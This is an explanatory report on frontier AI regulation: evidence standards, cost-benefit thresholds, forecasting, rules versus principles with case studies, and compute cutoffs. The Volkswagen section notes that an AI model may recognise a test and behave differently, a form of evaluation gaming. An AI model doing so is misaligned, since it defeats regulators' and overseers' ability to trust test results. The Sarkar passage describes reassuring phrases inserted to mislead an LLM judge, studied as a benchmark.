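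Casper and colleagues also fear that industry will use calls for evidence to stall regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress on tobacco opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had run research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In both debates, industry interests promoted biased research and publicised doubts to delay regulation.

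The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965, doctors could count the smokers who had died of lung cancer, so the industry was casting doubt on existing data. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, and much of the uncertainty about them is genuine. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the warnings proved right, which cannot show how often a demand for more evidence has prevented a bad law. Hiscott adds that some AI executives, unlike tobacco executives, publicise the dangers of their own products, though perhaps to persuade regulators to depend on them. The ozone layer is a closer precedent because, as Casper and colleagues recount, scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look.

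Casper and colleagues direct part of this criticism at Bommasani's group. Five of the group's seventeen members had not disclosed positions at companies such as Meta and Databricks. The group later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, and it disclosed individual ties when it published its 2025 recommendations.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring manufacturers to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can justify postponing substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process regulation generates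 the missing evidence. They list 15 objectives for this kind of regulation.

| Type | Objectives proposed by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Public institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of frontier models; intended uses and basic facts about each model; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; reports on use and impact after release; security measures; computing resources used; shutdown procedures |
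| Scrutiny of the documents | Access for regulators, with a redacted version for the public; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other measures | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reporting |

When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a public institute. New disclosure laws have since changed the position in the United States.

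Voluntary disclosure produces less evidence than mandatory disclosure, partly for legal reasons. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers' advice that companies avoid recording dangers in writing, because an opponent could use an engineer's worried email in court. If the law required every developer to record dangers, staying silent would no longer offer an advantage. Developers would also have a reason to act on the dangers they record, since a court could later ask why they did not.

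This effect makes the boundary between process and substance less clear than the food example suggests. A documentation duty that exposes companies to lawsuits can change what they build as well as what they report. Independent assessments can also be expensive. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. That answers the concern about cost for OpenAI or Google DeepMind but not for a smaller company, so the strength of the reply depends on which companies the rules cover. They also address the objection that reporting duties would lead to harsher rules later. They say this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

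### Where the sides agree

Casper and colleagues present Bommasani's 2024 article as an example of what they oppose, but the two groups now recommend similar first steps. Both want public institutes, risk assessments before release, public disclosure, incident reporting and protection for independent research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, likewise recommends that policymakers establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure".

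The agreement extends to people with very different expectations of AI. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is an article by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, and three writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, who expect a radical transformation within a decade. According to their abstract, both groups support transparency from developers, independent audits and more government capacity to track AI.

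The investors at a16z disagree more, because they want to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, while most of the 15 objectives apply to developers. Even the academics have not agreed on how much evidence should justify an expensive restriction. Transformer, an AI policy publication, proposes that anyone who asks for more evidence should show they are sincere by saying in advance what finding would change their mind. It also warns that legislation might take another 24 months after a model shows a dangerous capability.

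### Weighing the cost of a rule against the harm it prevents

A simple calculation can make this disagreement more precise. A government should adopt a rule if

**p × L × r > C**

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the rule, *L* is the loss if it happens, *r* is the share of that loss the rule would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the rule, including any benefits it delays. Dividing both sides by *L × r* gives the lowest probability at which the rule is worth adopting, C ÷ (L × r).

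Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI-assisted attack would cause $100 billion of damage, and a rule costing $0.5 billion would prevent 30% of it. The threshold probability of an attack is then 0.5 ÷ (100 × 0.3), or about 1.7%, so a government could be fairly confident that the attack will not happen and still be right to adopt the rule. If the rule cost $10 billion, the threshold would rise to about 33%. In this sense Bommasani's group is right that more committal policies need stronger evidence, but the required probability can still be quite low when failing to act could lead to great damage.

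Now suppose the government initially estimates a 5% chance of the attack and can test whether the model has the dangerous ability. For simplicity, assume the attack will happen if the model has the ability and not otherwise. The test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them, along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones. A flagged model therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30%. Of the 865 models that pass, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%. The government should adopt the rule only if the test flags the model.

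| Choice in the illustrative example | Calculation | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 5% × $30 billion − $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Test first, with an instant result, and adopt only if positive | 4% × $30 billion − 13.5% × $0.5 billion | about $1.13 billion |

Testing first is better by about $0.13 billion, because it usually spares the government the cost of an unnecessary rule. But real tests take time, and the attack could come before the results. The advantage disappears once waiting allows about 11% of the harm that the rule could have prevented. If the attack were equally likely to come at any time over five years, that would take less than seven months, well short of the RAISE Act's eighteen months.

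A test is also useful only if its result could change the decision. If poor elicitation meant the test detected 60% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a model that passed would still have a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. This is above the threshold, so the government should adopt the rule whatever the result and has no reason to wait for the test.

The example helps explain why people who disagree about AI can agree on testing. A sceptic who starts at 1% would reject the rule today, but a positive result would raise that estimate to about 7.5%, well above the threshold. Someone who starts at 5% and someone who starts at 1% should therefore act the same way once the results are in, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. One option is to delay the product instead of the rule. For example, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited a preview of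 GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed.

### Where the formula fails

The formula requires an estimate of probability, and often nobody has a good one. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely each one is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is harder still, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong. They also point to what they call the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to infer future risks only from past experience.

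Their remedy is for one team to write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and for insurance underwriters, working independently, to estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US terrorism insurance programme already does something similar. In 2024, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. Underwriters still cannot price a disaster that nobody has imagined, but this method lengthens the list of disasters considered. A regulator can also use the formula in reverse. Officials who cannot say whether the probability is 3% or 8% may still agree that it is above 1.7%.

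**Irreversible harm.** The formula gives one loss of $100 billion the same weight as a hundred losses of $1 billion, though a society may recover from the small losses and not from the large one. This is the main argument for the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the principle in their book *AI Snake Oil*, according to Casper and colleagues. Taken literally, the principle gives no guidance when regulating and not regulating could both do lasting damage, and a bad law can be difficult to repeal. Precaution is easier to defend when the government can withdraw a rule quickly, because a mistake then costs only what companies spent on compliance while the rule was in force.

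Calculating *L* also involves disputed values, since someone must decide how much human lives are worth. The total doesn't show who would bear which harms. A restriction on open models would burden their developers and users, while an attack could harm anybody. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a question of legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that expressing a guess as a percentage does not make it less controversial.

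Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be helpful even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In a comment on their essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander was willing to support such policies but objected to part of their reasoning. He argued that if forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the danger.

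### Whether forecasts should count as evidence

Governments already rely on forecasts in other fields. Bommasani's group notes that health policy generally rests on trials and observational data, while economic policy also draws on theoretical models such as macroeconomic forecasts. Recent results make it possible to check how good forecasts about AI have been.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, found that his own forecasts had also mostly been too cautious.

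| Measure in Todd's comparison | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
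| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

These misses are less independent than they look. Todd attributes many of his own to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, so forecasts of many different measures were too low. If progress had slowed, they might all have been too high. Todd also chose which forecasts to include. Still, errors this large and consistent give regulators a reason to plan for faster progress than the typical forecast.

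Regulators who rely only on current test results are still making a forecast. If they base a law that takes effect in eighteen months on today's tests, they are assuming that models will not change before then. That assumption would have been less accurate than any of the forecasts in Todd's comparison. Regulators should therefore count capability forecasts as evidence about when a requirement will be needed, provided they treat the forecasts as ranges and check them against results.

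Forecasts of harm deserve less trust than forecasts of capabilities. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right, so a big error about capabilities need not mean a similar error about consequences. There is hardly any record against which to check forecasts of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but no comparable set of cases exists for human extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put that risk at 3% by 2100 and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of debate changed few minds.

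A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that their estimates of very rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would hugely exaggerate the rarest risks, yet a common scoring method would need around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Their argument is strongest for extinction and weaker for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough for analysts to compare forecasts with events.

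A regulator can separate the two kinds of forecast by splitting *p* into the chance that a model gains a dangerous ability and the chance of harm once it has. Suppose harm is 10% likely once a model has the ability. Raising the chance that a model gains the ability from 50% to 80% then raises *p* from 5% to 8%, and the rule in the example is worth adopting either way. If harm is only 1% likely, the rule isn't worth adopting even if a model is certain to gain the ability. Todd's findings help a regulator estimate when a model will gain the ability, but not how likely harm is afterwards.

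The regulator must also forecast what the rule will achieve. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, as an open challenge. Estimating *r* is a conditional question, and a wrong answer can reverse the decision. If the rule in the example prevented 10% of the harm instead of 30%, the threshold would rise from 1.7% to 5%, and a government whose own estimate was 5% would gain nothing by adopting the rule immediately.

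## When general principles work better than specific rules

A government that has decided to act still has to choose how much detail to settle in advance. Lawmakers can write a good rule only if they know what companies ought to do. A principle requires less knowledge, but someone has to work out the details later, which also costs money.

### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares these costs. (American lawyers often call principles "standards", as Kaplow does.) A rule usually costs more to write, because officials must work out the right conduct before anyone acts. But a principle usually costs more to use, because each company has to decide what the principle requires, often with lawyers' help, and a court or regulator has to decide again when it judges what the company did.

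The government pays to write a rule once, but the savings come every time someone applies it, so a rule makes more sense the more often people use it. Let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving per use, and *N* the number of uses before the rule goes out of date. The rule is the cheaper choice if

**N × s > F**

and it breaks even after F ÷ s uses.

A speed limit easily repays the cost of writing it because millions of drivers use it every day. A rule for frontier AI would be used far less often. Suppose a detailed testing protocol costs $8 million more to write than a general duty to test models adequately, but saves the developer and the regulator a combined $0.4 million on each model release. The protocol breaks even after 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 releases, which takes a year if developers release 20 models a year. If new methods make the protocol obsolete in six months, developers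 will have used it only 10 times, and it will have saved $4 million, half its extra cost.

Such a rule can still be worthwhile if it is cheap to revise. Suppose the regulator can update the protocol every six months for $3 million. Each update saves $4 million before it expires, a net gain of $1 million, so four updates recover the initial loss and the protocol breaks even after two and a half years. An agency that can revise its rules quickly can therefore justify more specific ones than a legislature that needs eighteen months to change a rule.

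The costs of writing and applying a law are only part of the comparison. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule, if they can find out cheaply what it requires, than a principle that gets its content only after they have acted. On the other hand, a rule can require the wrong thing. If *b* is the harm that better compliance prevents per release, and *m* is the extra harm per release from a rule that no longer fits the technology, the condition becomes

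**N × (s + b − m) > F**

If *b* is $0.2 million and *m* is zero, the protocol in the example breaks even after 14 releases instead of 20. If the protocol is so outdated that *m* is $0.7 million, it does more harm than good at every release and never breaks even. For frontier AI, *m* may well be the largest of these terms, and it is also the hardest to estimate.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law gets its content from how simple the law is. Critics complain that rules forbid harmless conduct and permit harmful conduct. For example, a 70-mile-per-hour limit lets people drive at 70 in fog. The limit has this defect because it is simple, and a longer rule could set a lower speed for fog. A standard such as "reasonable speed" can be just as crude if a judge applies it carelessly. A regulator can therefore sometimes fix this defect in an AI rule by adding detail, provided it knows which detail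 to add.

The simple model leaves out an advantage that developers have under a principle. Whether a safeguard is reasonable depends partly on its cost, which the developer knows better than the regulator does. Under a principle, the developer can exaggerate that cost every time the regulator questions its conduct, whereas under a rule, exaggerating helps it mainly while officials are drafting the rule.

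### Advantages and defects of each form

Schuett and colleagues compare rules and principles on a wider range of points, drawing on research into older industries.

| | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed at the start | Lawmakers must know which conduct is adequate | Lawmakers need to know only the goal |
| Who finds the method | The government, which may lack the expertise | The company, which is more likely to have it |
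| When technology changes | Officials must update the text often | The text stays usable for longer |
| Legal certainty | Companies can tell in advance what is allowed | Companies know less, and officials have more room for bias |
| New safety methods | Companies gain little by inventing better ones | Companies have a reason to look for better ones |
| Typical compliance problem | Companies tick boxes or exploit loopholes | Bold companies do too little and cautious ones too much |
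| Enforcement | Usually cheaper, because officials compare conduct with a fixed text | Usually dearer, because officials judge case by case |
| Responsibility for failure | Lawmakers answer for a rule that misses its goal | Lawmakers and companies share it, and each may blame the other |

Several of these advantages depend on the regulator. A principle encourages a company to invent better safeguards only if the company expects somebody to notice when its safeguards are poor. Otherwise the company can save money by doing less.

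### How specific, and who fills in the details

Schuett and colleagues propose that governments make two decisions for each requirement, instead of choosing one approach for a whole law. The first decision sets a limit on how specific the requirement can be. To set it, officials should ask how well they understand the risk, whether they know what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and how closely companies' interests match the public's.

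Detailed rules make sense in US biosafety guidance, which sorts laboratories into levels according to the organisms they handle and lists precautions for each level, down to the location of handwashing sinks. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on this scheme. But microbiologists had long experience of laboratory infections when they wrote their precautions, and nobody has comparable experience of frontier AI.

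The second decision is who should write the detail. It could be the legislature, a regulator, or a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization, whose technical standards are usually voluntary. The best choice is a body that has the relevant knowledge, can revise the text as often as necessary, and shares the goal of the law, but one body rarely has all three qualities. A standards body can draw on industry experts, but companies may dominate it, and it can be slow if everyone has to agree. A regulator is easier to hold to the public interest, but it might care only about preventing accidents and ignore the harm to innovation. A government that delegates to a standards body can keep some control by retaining the power to decide whether following the standard counts as complying with the law.

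For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues propose starting with binding principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and supervising developers closely. Before releasing a system, developers might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators would have powers to investigate and to correct poor practice, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent organisations would test models and check that companies follow their own policies. Governments would urgently hire and train people who can judge safety cases and developers' practices.

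Schuett and colleagues propose that AI regulation start with principles and gradually shift towards rules. US nuclear regulation went the other way. It began with specific requirements for reactors and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after accidents such as Three Mile Island had shown that the requirements could be a heavy burden and still fail. But Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than industry did, because the US military had developed it. AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies, which makes early detailed rules even riskier.

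### Reporting is ready for rules, testing is not

Schuett and colleagues apply their questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. They conclude that duties to report information can already be quite specific. Governments know roughly what to ask for, and many developers already publish documents describing their models. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, so a vague duty would let them disclose very little. Regulators have long experience of collecting information and can write these requirements without a standards body.

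Kaplow's comparison also supports using specific rules for reporting. A 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, like the one in New York's law, is easy to write and does not become obsolete when models improve.

Schuett and colleagues think requirements to test models should stay general for now. The most general version would tell developers to use adequate methods. A slightly more specific one could name capability evaluations and red teaming, list the kinds of ability to look for, require outside testers, and oblige companies to consider the results before release. The most specific version would prescribe the whole testing regime, which they advise against even in a voluntary standard. The main obstacle is elicitation, since the best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ from one model to the next, and a developer's own staff usually know their model best.

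A law passed in 2025 that named METR's tasks would have gone out of date within about a year, once the strongest models became too capable for the tasks to measure. Under a general duty, a regulator can still require developers to report how they tested and what they found. These reports make the duty easier to supervise, and regulators could later use them to decide which methods to write into rules.

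### Seven assumptions behind starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their recommendation and accept that more rules might be better if some of those assumptions are wrong. They wrote in 2024, so we can now compare the assumptions with two years of further evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | Bengio and colleagues found that scientists still cannot predict or explain much of what models do; most forecasts in Todd's comparison were too low | Yes |
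| Many safety practices are immature | METR's tasks became too easy, and Anthropic plans to retire one of its biology tests | Yes for testing, less so for reporting |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | METR and SecureBio run useful tests from outside, but METR had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 | Partly |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who advise companies not to record dangers in writing; Anthropic nevertheless added biological safeguards without proof that they were necessary | Yes, though companies vary |
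| Regulators have limited expertise and information | Developers still keep much of what they know to themselves, and specialist offices such as New York's are new | Yes, but governments can change this |
| Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Anthropic's chemistry experts disagreed widely about the same model, and AI regulators have little record of making such judgements | Unproven |
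| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue by July 2026, but the EU's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models | Yes for the largest companies |

The assumption that safety innovation happens inside companies is weaker than it seems. Schuett and colleagues cite a training method from OpenAI as an example of such progress, but they also credit METR, a nonprofit, with first developing the kind of safety framework they want developers to adopt. Outsiders can invent good safety practices, but they often lack the access to try them on the newest models. A disclosure or access rule could reduce this problem.

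Legal uncertainty is a bigger burden for small companies than for OpenAI. Starting with principles is therefore easier to defend when a law covers only a handful of large developers. If the law also covers smaller ones, it should give them more detail, perhaps as examples of conduct that the regulator will accept.

Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether principles or rules work better when companies have poor incentives. A company that cares little about safety may interpret a principle as weakly as it can, but it may also look for loopholes in a rule. Someone has to watch it closely in either case.

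Regulating by general principles depends heavily on regulators being able to judge what companies do. Judging a safety case is plausibly easier than inventing a testing regime, just as a patient can sometimes recognise a bad diagnosis without being able to make a good one. But developers employ people who write persuasively, and regulators who lack independent knowledge of the subject can mistake a persuasive argument for a sound one.

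Regulators short of experts might use AI to help apply principles. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested whether a language model could apply two British financial principles to invented promotions for cryptoassets. On ordinary texts, the model correctly judged whether a promotion was "fair, clear and not misleading" 96% of the time, and whether it met a duty to deliver good outcomes for customers 74% of the time. Sarkar then inserted reassuring phrases, such as a statement that the client could absorb a total loss, into promotions that still failed to comply. Accuracy fell to 27% on the good-outcomes duty but was still 92% on the other principle.

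The experiment was small, with 28 altered texts for the two principles together. Sarkar alone decided the correct answers, and the main judge was a single open-weight model. The experiment also didn't measure how well human officials would do. Still, the way the model failed is relevant to AI safety documents. Sarkar attributes the fall to short factual claims that the model accepted as evidence of good outcomes. A developer could similarly write that it has "robust safeguards" without improving them. An official reading a safety case needs to ask for the test results behind such a claim and have someone repeat some of the tests.

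### UK financial supervision before and after 2008

Until 2013, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised British banks and other financial firms. Its eleven binding Principles for Businesses included duties to manage risks adequately and to treat customers fairly, and it could fine a firm for breaking any of them. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) described the FSA as a leader in regulating by principles and reported that it planned to rely much more on broad principles and less on detailed rules.

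In September 2007, savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock to withdraw their money. The bank had funded its mortgages largely by borrowing from financial markets, and the markets had stopped lending. The government nationalised it in February 2008, and in March the FSA published an internal audit of how it had supervised the bank. The auditors found that too few people had been watching the bank and that supervisors had not pressed its managers hard enough about its weak business model. Northern Rock had been under a binding duty to manage its risks throughout, but such a duty has little effect if nobody examines how a firm is meeting it.

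Critics blamed the principles. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, agrees that the crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles-based regulation but notes that detailed rules did little better. For instance, international rules set how much capital banks had to hold against different assets, so banks moved risky assets into separate companies to which the rules applied less strictly. The crisis therefore gives little reason to think that rules would have saved Northern Rock. It suggests that both rules and principles fail when supervisors accept a bank's own view of its risks.

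In a later dispute over payment protection insurance, general principles closed a gap in the specific rules, though years after most of the sales. British banks had sold the insurance to millions of borrowers, many of whom did not need it or could never have claimed on it. The banks argued in court that they should not owe compensation under the principles if they had followed the specific sales rules. The High Court rejected this argument in April 2011, and banks and other lenders eventually paid more than £38 billion. The case also shows the uncertainty that companies dislike about principles, since a bank could follow the sales rules and still owe compensation.

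The FSA began to supervise more intensively after the crisis, and in 2013 two new regulators replaced it. Britain kept its general principles for financial firms, and since July 2023 the Consumer Duty has also required firms to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers. British regulators evidently thought principles were still worth using once they had strengthened supervision.

AI regulators, like the FSA, depend on information from firms and find it difficult to challenge a company that is growing fast and seems successful. But they have no equivalent of the standard-format accounts and long history of failures that bank supervisors could use. Governments could also limit the damage from a failing bank by lending it money or taking it over, but they cannot recall a model's weights once a developer has published them.

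Black (2008) argues in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that principles can provide an effective and lasting system of regulation, but only if there is some trust between regulators and firms. Many of the difficulties she describes also arise with detailed rules. The need for trust is a reason to begin AI regulation with duties that let a regulator check what companies tell it, since it has had little time to learn which of them are reliable.

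### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act of 1991 replaced local construction bylaws with a national code that set goals. One provision required outer walls and roofs to resist moisture adequately. Builders could either follow detailed methods that the authorities had already accepted or persuade an inspector that another design would work just as well. The government expected this freedom to lower costs and encourage new materials.

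During the 1990s, many builders in New Zealand built Mediterranean-style houses with smooth, plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water entered through cracks and badly sealed windows. Many walls had no gap to let it drain, so the timber inside stayed wet and rotted. Local councils and private certifiers had approved these houses, and the certifiers competed for builders' business. An official inquiry reported on the scale of the problem in 2002. In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

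In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), which Schuett and colleagues cite, the political scientist Peter May traced the failure to weak accountability. The code gave builders and inspectors more freedom without making sure that someone would answer for the results. The Building Act of 2004 required official accreditation for the bodies that approve building work and created a licensing scheme for builders.

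The principle was only one cause of the damage. In the late 1990s, the authorities accepted untreated timber for house frames as one of the detailed methods that met the code. Untreated timber rots faster when wet, so this approval made the damage worse. Officials can make mistakes in a general code or in a detailed annex, and a mistake in the annex may spread faster because builders who follow it have official approval.

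Two features of the case are worrying for AI. The damage stayed hidden inside the walls for years, so builders and inspectors were slow to learn that their judgements were wrong. Some inspectors also depended for their income on the people they inspected, as AI auditors might if developers choose and pay them. But New Zealand had thousands of small builders, too many for any regulator to know well, whereas frontier AI developers are few enough for a regulator to follow each one closely. Builders also had centuries of experience with roof overhangs and damp timber, so New Zealand could have written good moisture rules from the start. AI regulators cannot yet write good rules for most dangerous capabilities.

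### Volkswagen and the emissions test

A precise requirement can fail because companies know how officials will measure compliance. American regulators limited nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars and tested the cars in a laboratory, running them on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road.

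Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and published their results in 2014. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Schuett and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of how companies can game rules.

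The precise emissions limit was useful because the researchers could compare their road measurements with it. A duty to keep emissions "reasonable" would have given Volkswagen more room to argue. The weakness was the predictable test, and European regulators responded by adding tests on real roads from 2017. American law also had a general ban on any device that weakened the emissions controls in normal driving. The ban covered Volkswagen's software even though no official had foreseen how it would work.

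AI developers could cheat in a similar way by training a model on the test questions or by adding safeguards that work only in the tested situations. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose. Punishing dishonest managers would not prevent this. Both problems are also harder to detect than Volkswagen's cheating, because testers can measure a car's emissions in grams per mile on any road but have no instrument that measures how much a model would help an attacker. Regulators can still copy part of the remedy by keeping certain tests secret, varying them, and comparing the results with how people use the model after release.

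### Conditions that favour each form

A specific rule works best when officials know which conduct reduces the risk, expect that knowledge to last, and can easily check compliance. The case for one is stronger if many companies must follow it or if small companies need certainty. For frontier AI, duties to report incidents, publish safety documents and keep records meet most of these conditions. So do some ordinary security measures, although Schuett and colleagues place security as a whole between specific rules and general principles because attacks specific to AI are still new.

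Principles work better than specific rules for duties that depend on the particular model, such as drawing out its abilities or choosing safeguards. A rule on these subjects would probably go out of date before its benefits justified the work of writing it. Principles require regulators to judge each case separately, but the small number of frontier developers limits that work.

The most serious objection is that principles become self-regulation if nobody in government can judge how companies apply them. The developer decides what "acceptable risk" means and writes a document to show that it has met its own definition, and no regulator challenges it. Black reports that opponents of principles in finance called them lax regulation, and the supervision of Northern Rock gave them a good example. The objection is strong for AI. Schuett and colleagues recommend principles partly because regulators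 know too little to write rules, but that lack of knowledge also makes it hard to supervise how companies apply principles.

One proposal is that governments should build expertise while they adopt a general principle, but a government may pass the principle and never hire the experts. Detailed technical rules would not solve this problem either. A regulator that cannot judge a safety case is unlikely to write a good testing protocol, and it may reassure the public by enforcing a bad one.

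A weak regulator does better with simple rules that it can enforce immediately and learn from. It can check whether a company has filed its test results on time, reported an incident or given an outside tester access, even if it cannot yet judge the results. The law can also include a binding principle, so that a company cannot escape responsibility by exploiting a gap in the reporting rules. It can require the developer to show that a model is acceptably safe, rather than requiring the regulator to prove that it is dangerous. Missing evidence would then count against the developer, but someone with enough expertise to reject the safety case would still have to read it.

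## Deciding which models and companies are covered

A law on frontier AI has to specify who it applies to. Some of its duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft during training, begin before anyone can test the model, so legislators look for a cutoff based on something the developer knows in advance.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets out criteria for such a cutoff. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department must consider. Developers should be able to tell easily whether the law applies to them, if possible before they start training, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

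Most legislators have based coverage on training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives two advantages of this measure: models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the compute before training begins. SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above its threshold, according to the National Law Review, so its duties can start as soon as training begins.

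### Calculating training compute

For language models, a simple approximation gives the total:

**C = 6 × N × D**

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

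Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 threshold in US state laws. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The model in the example would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

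For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. An official who used 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was well above the threshold.

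### The cutoffs compared

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, compares the cutoffs in American and European measures. (It defines FLOP as operations per second, but that is a measure of a computer's speed. The laws count total operations, however long they take.)

| Measure | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10^23 FLOP |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission |
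| California's SB 53, basic duties | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| California's SB 53, main duties, and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668 (a bill) | More than $5 million of compute for the model and more than $100 million for all the developer's models over 12 months |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million in training cost, with lower figures for modified versions |
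| President Biden's executive order of 2023 (since revoked) | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |

The EU's basic duties concern documentation and copyright. Providers can contest the presumption of systemic risk that applies above 10^25.

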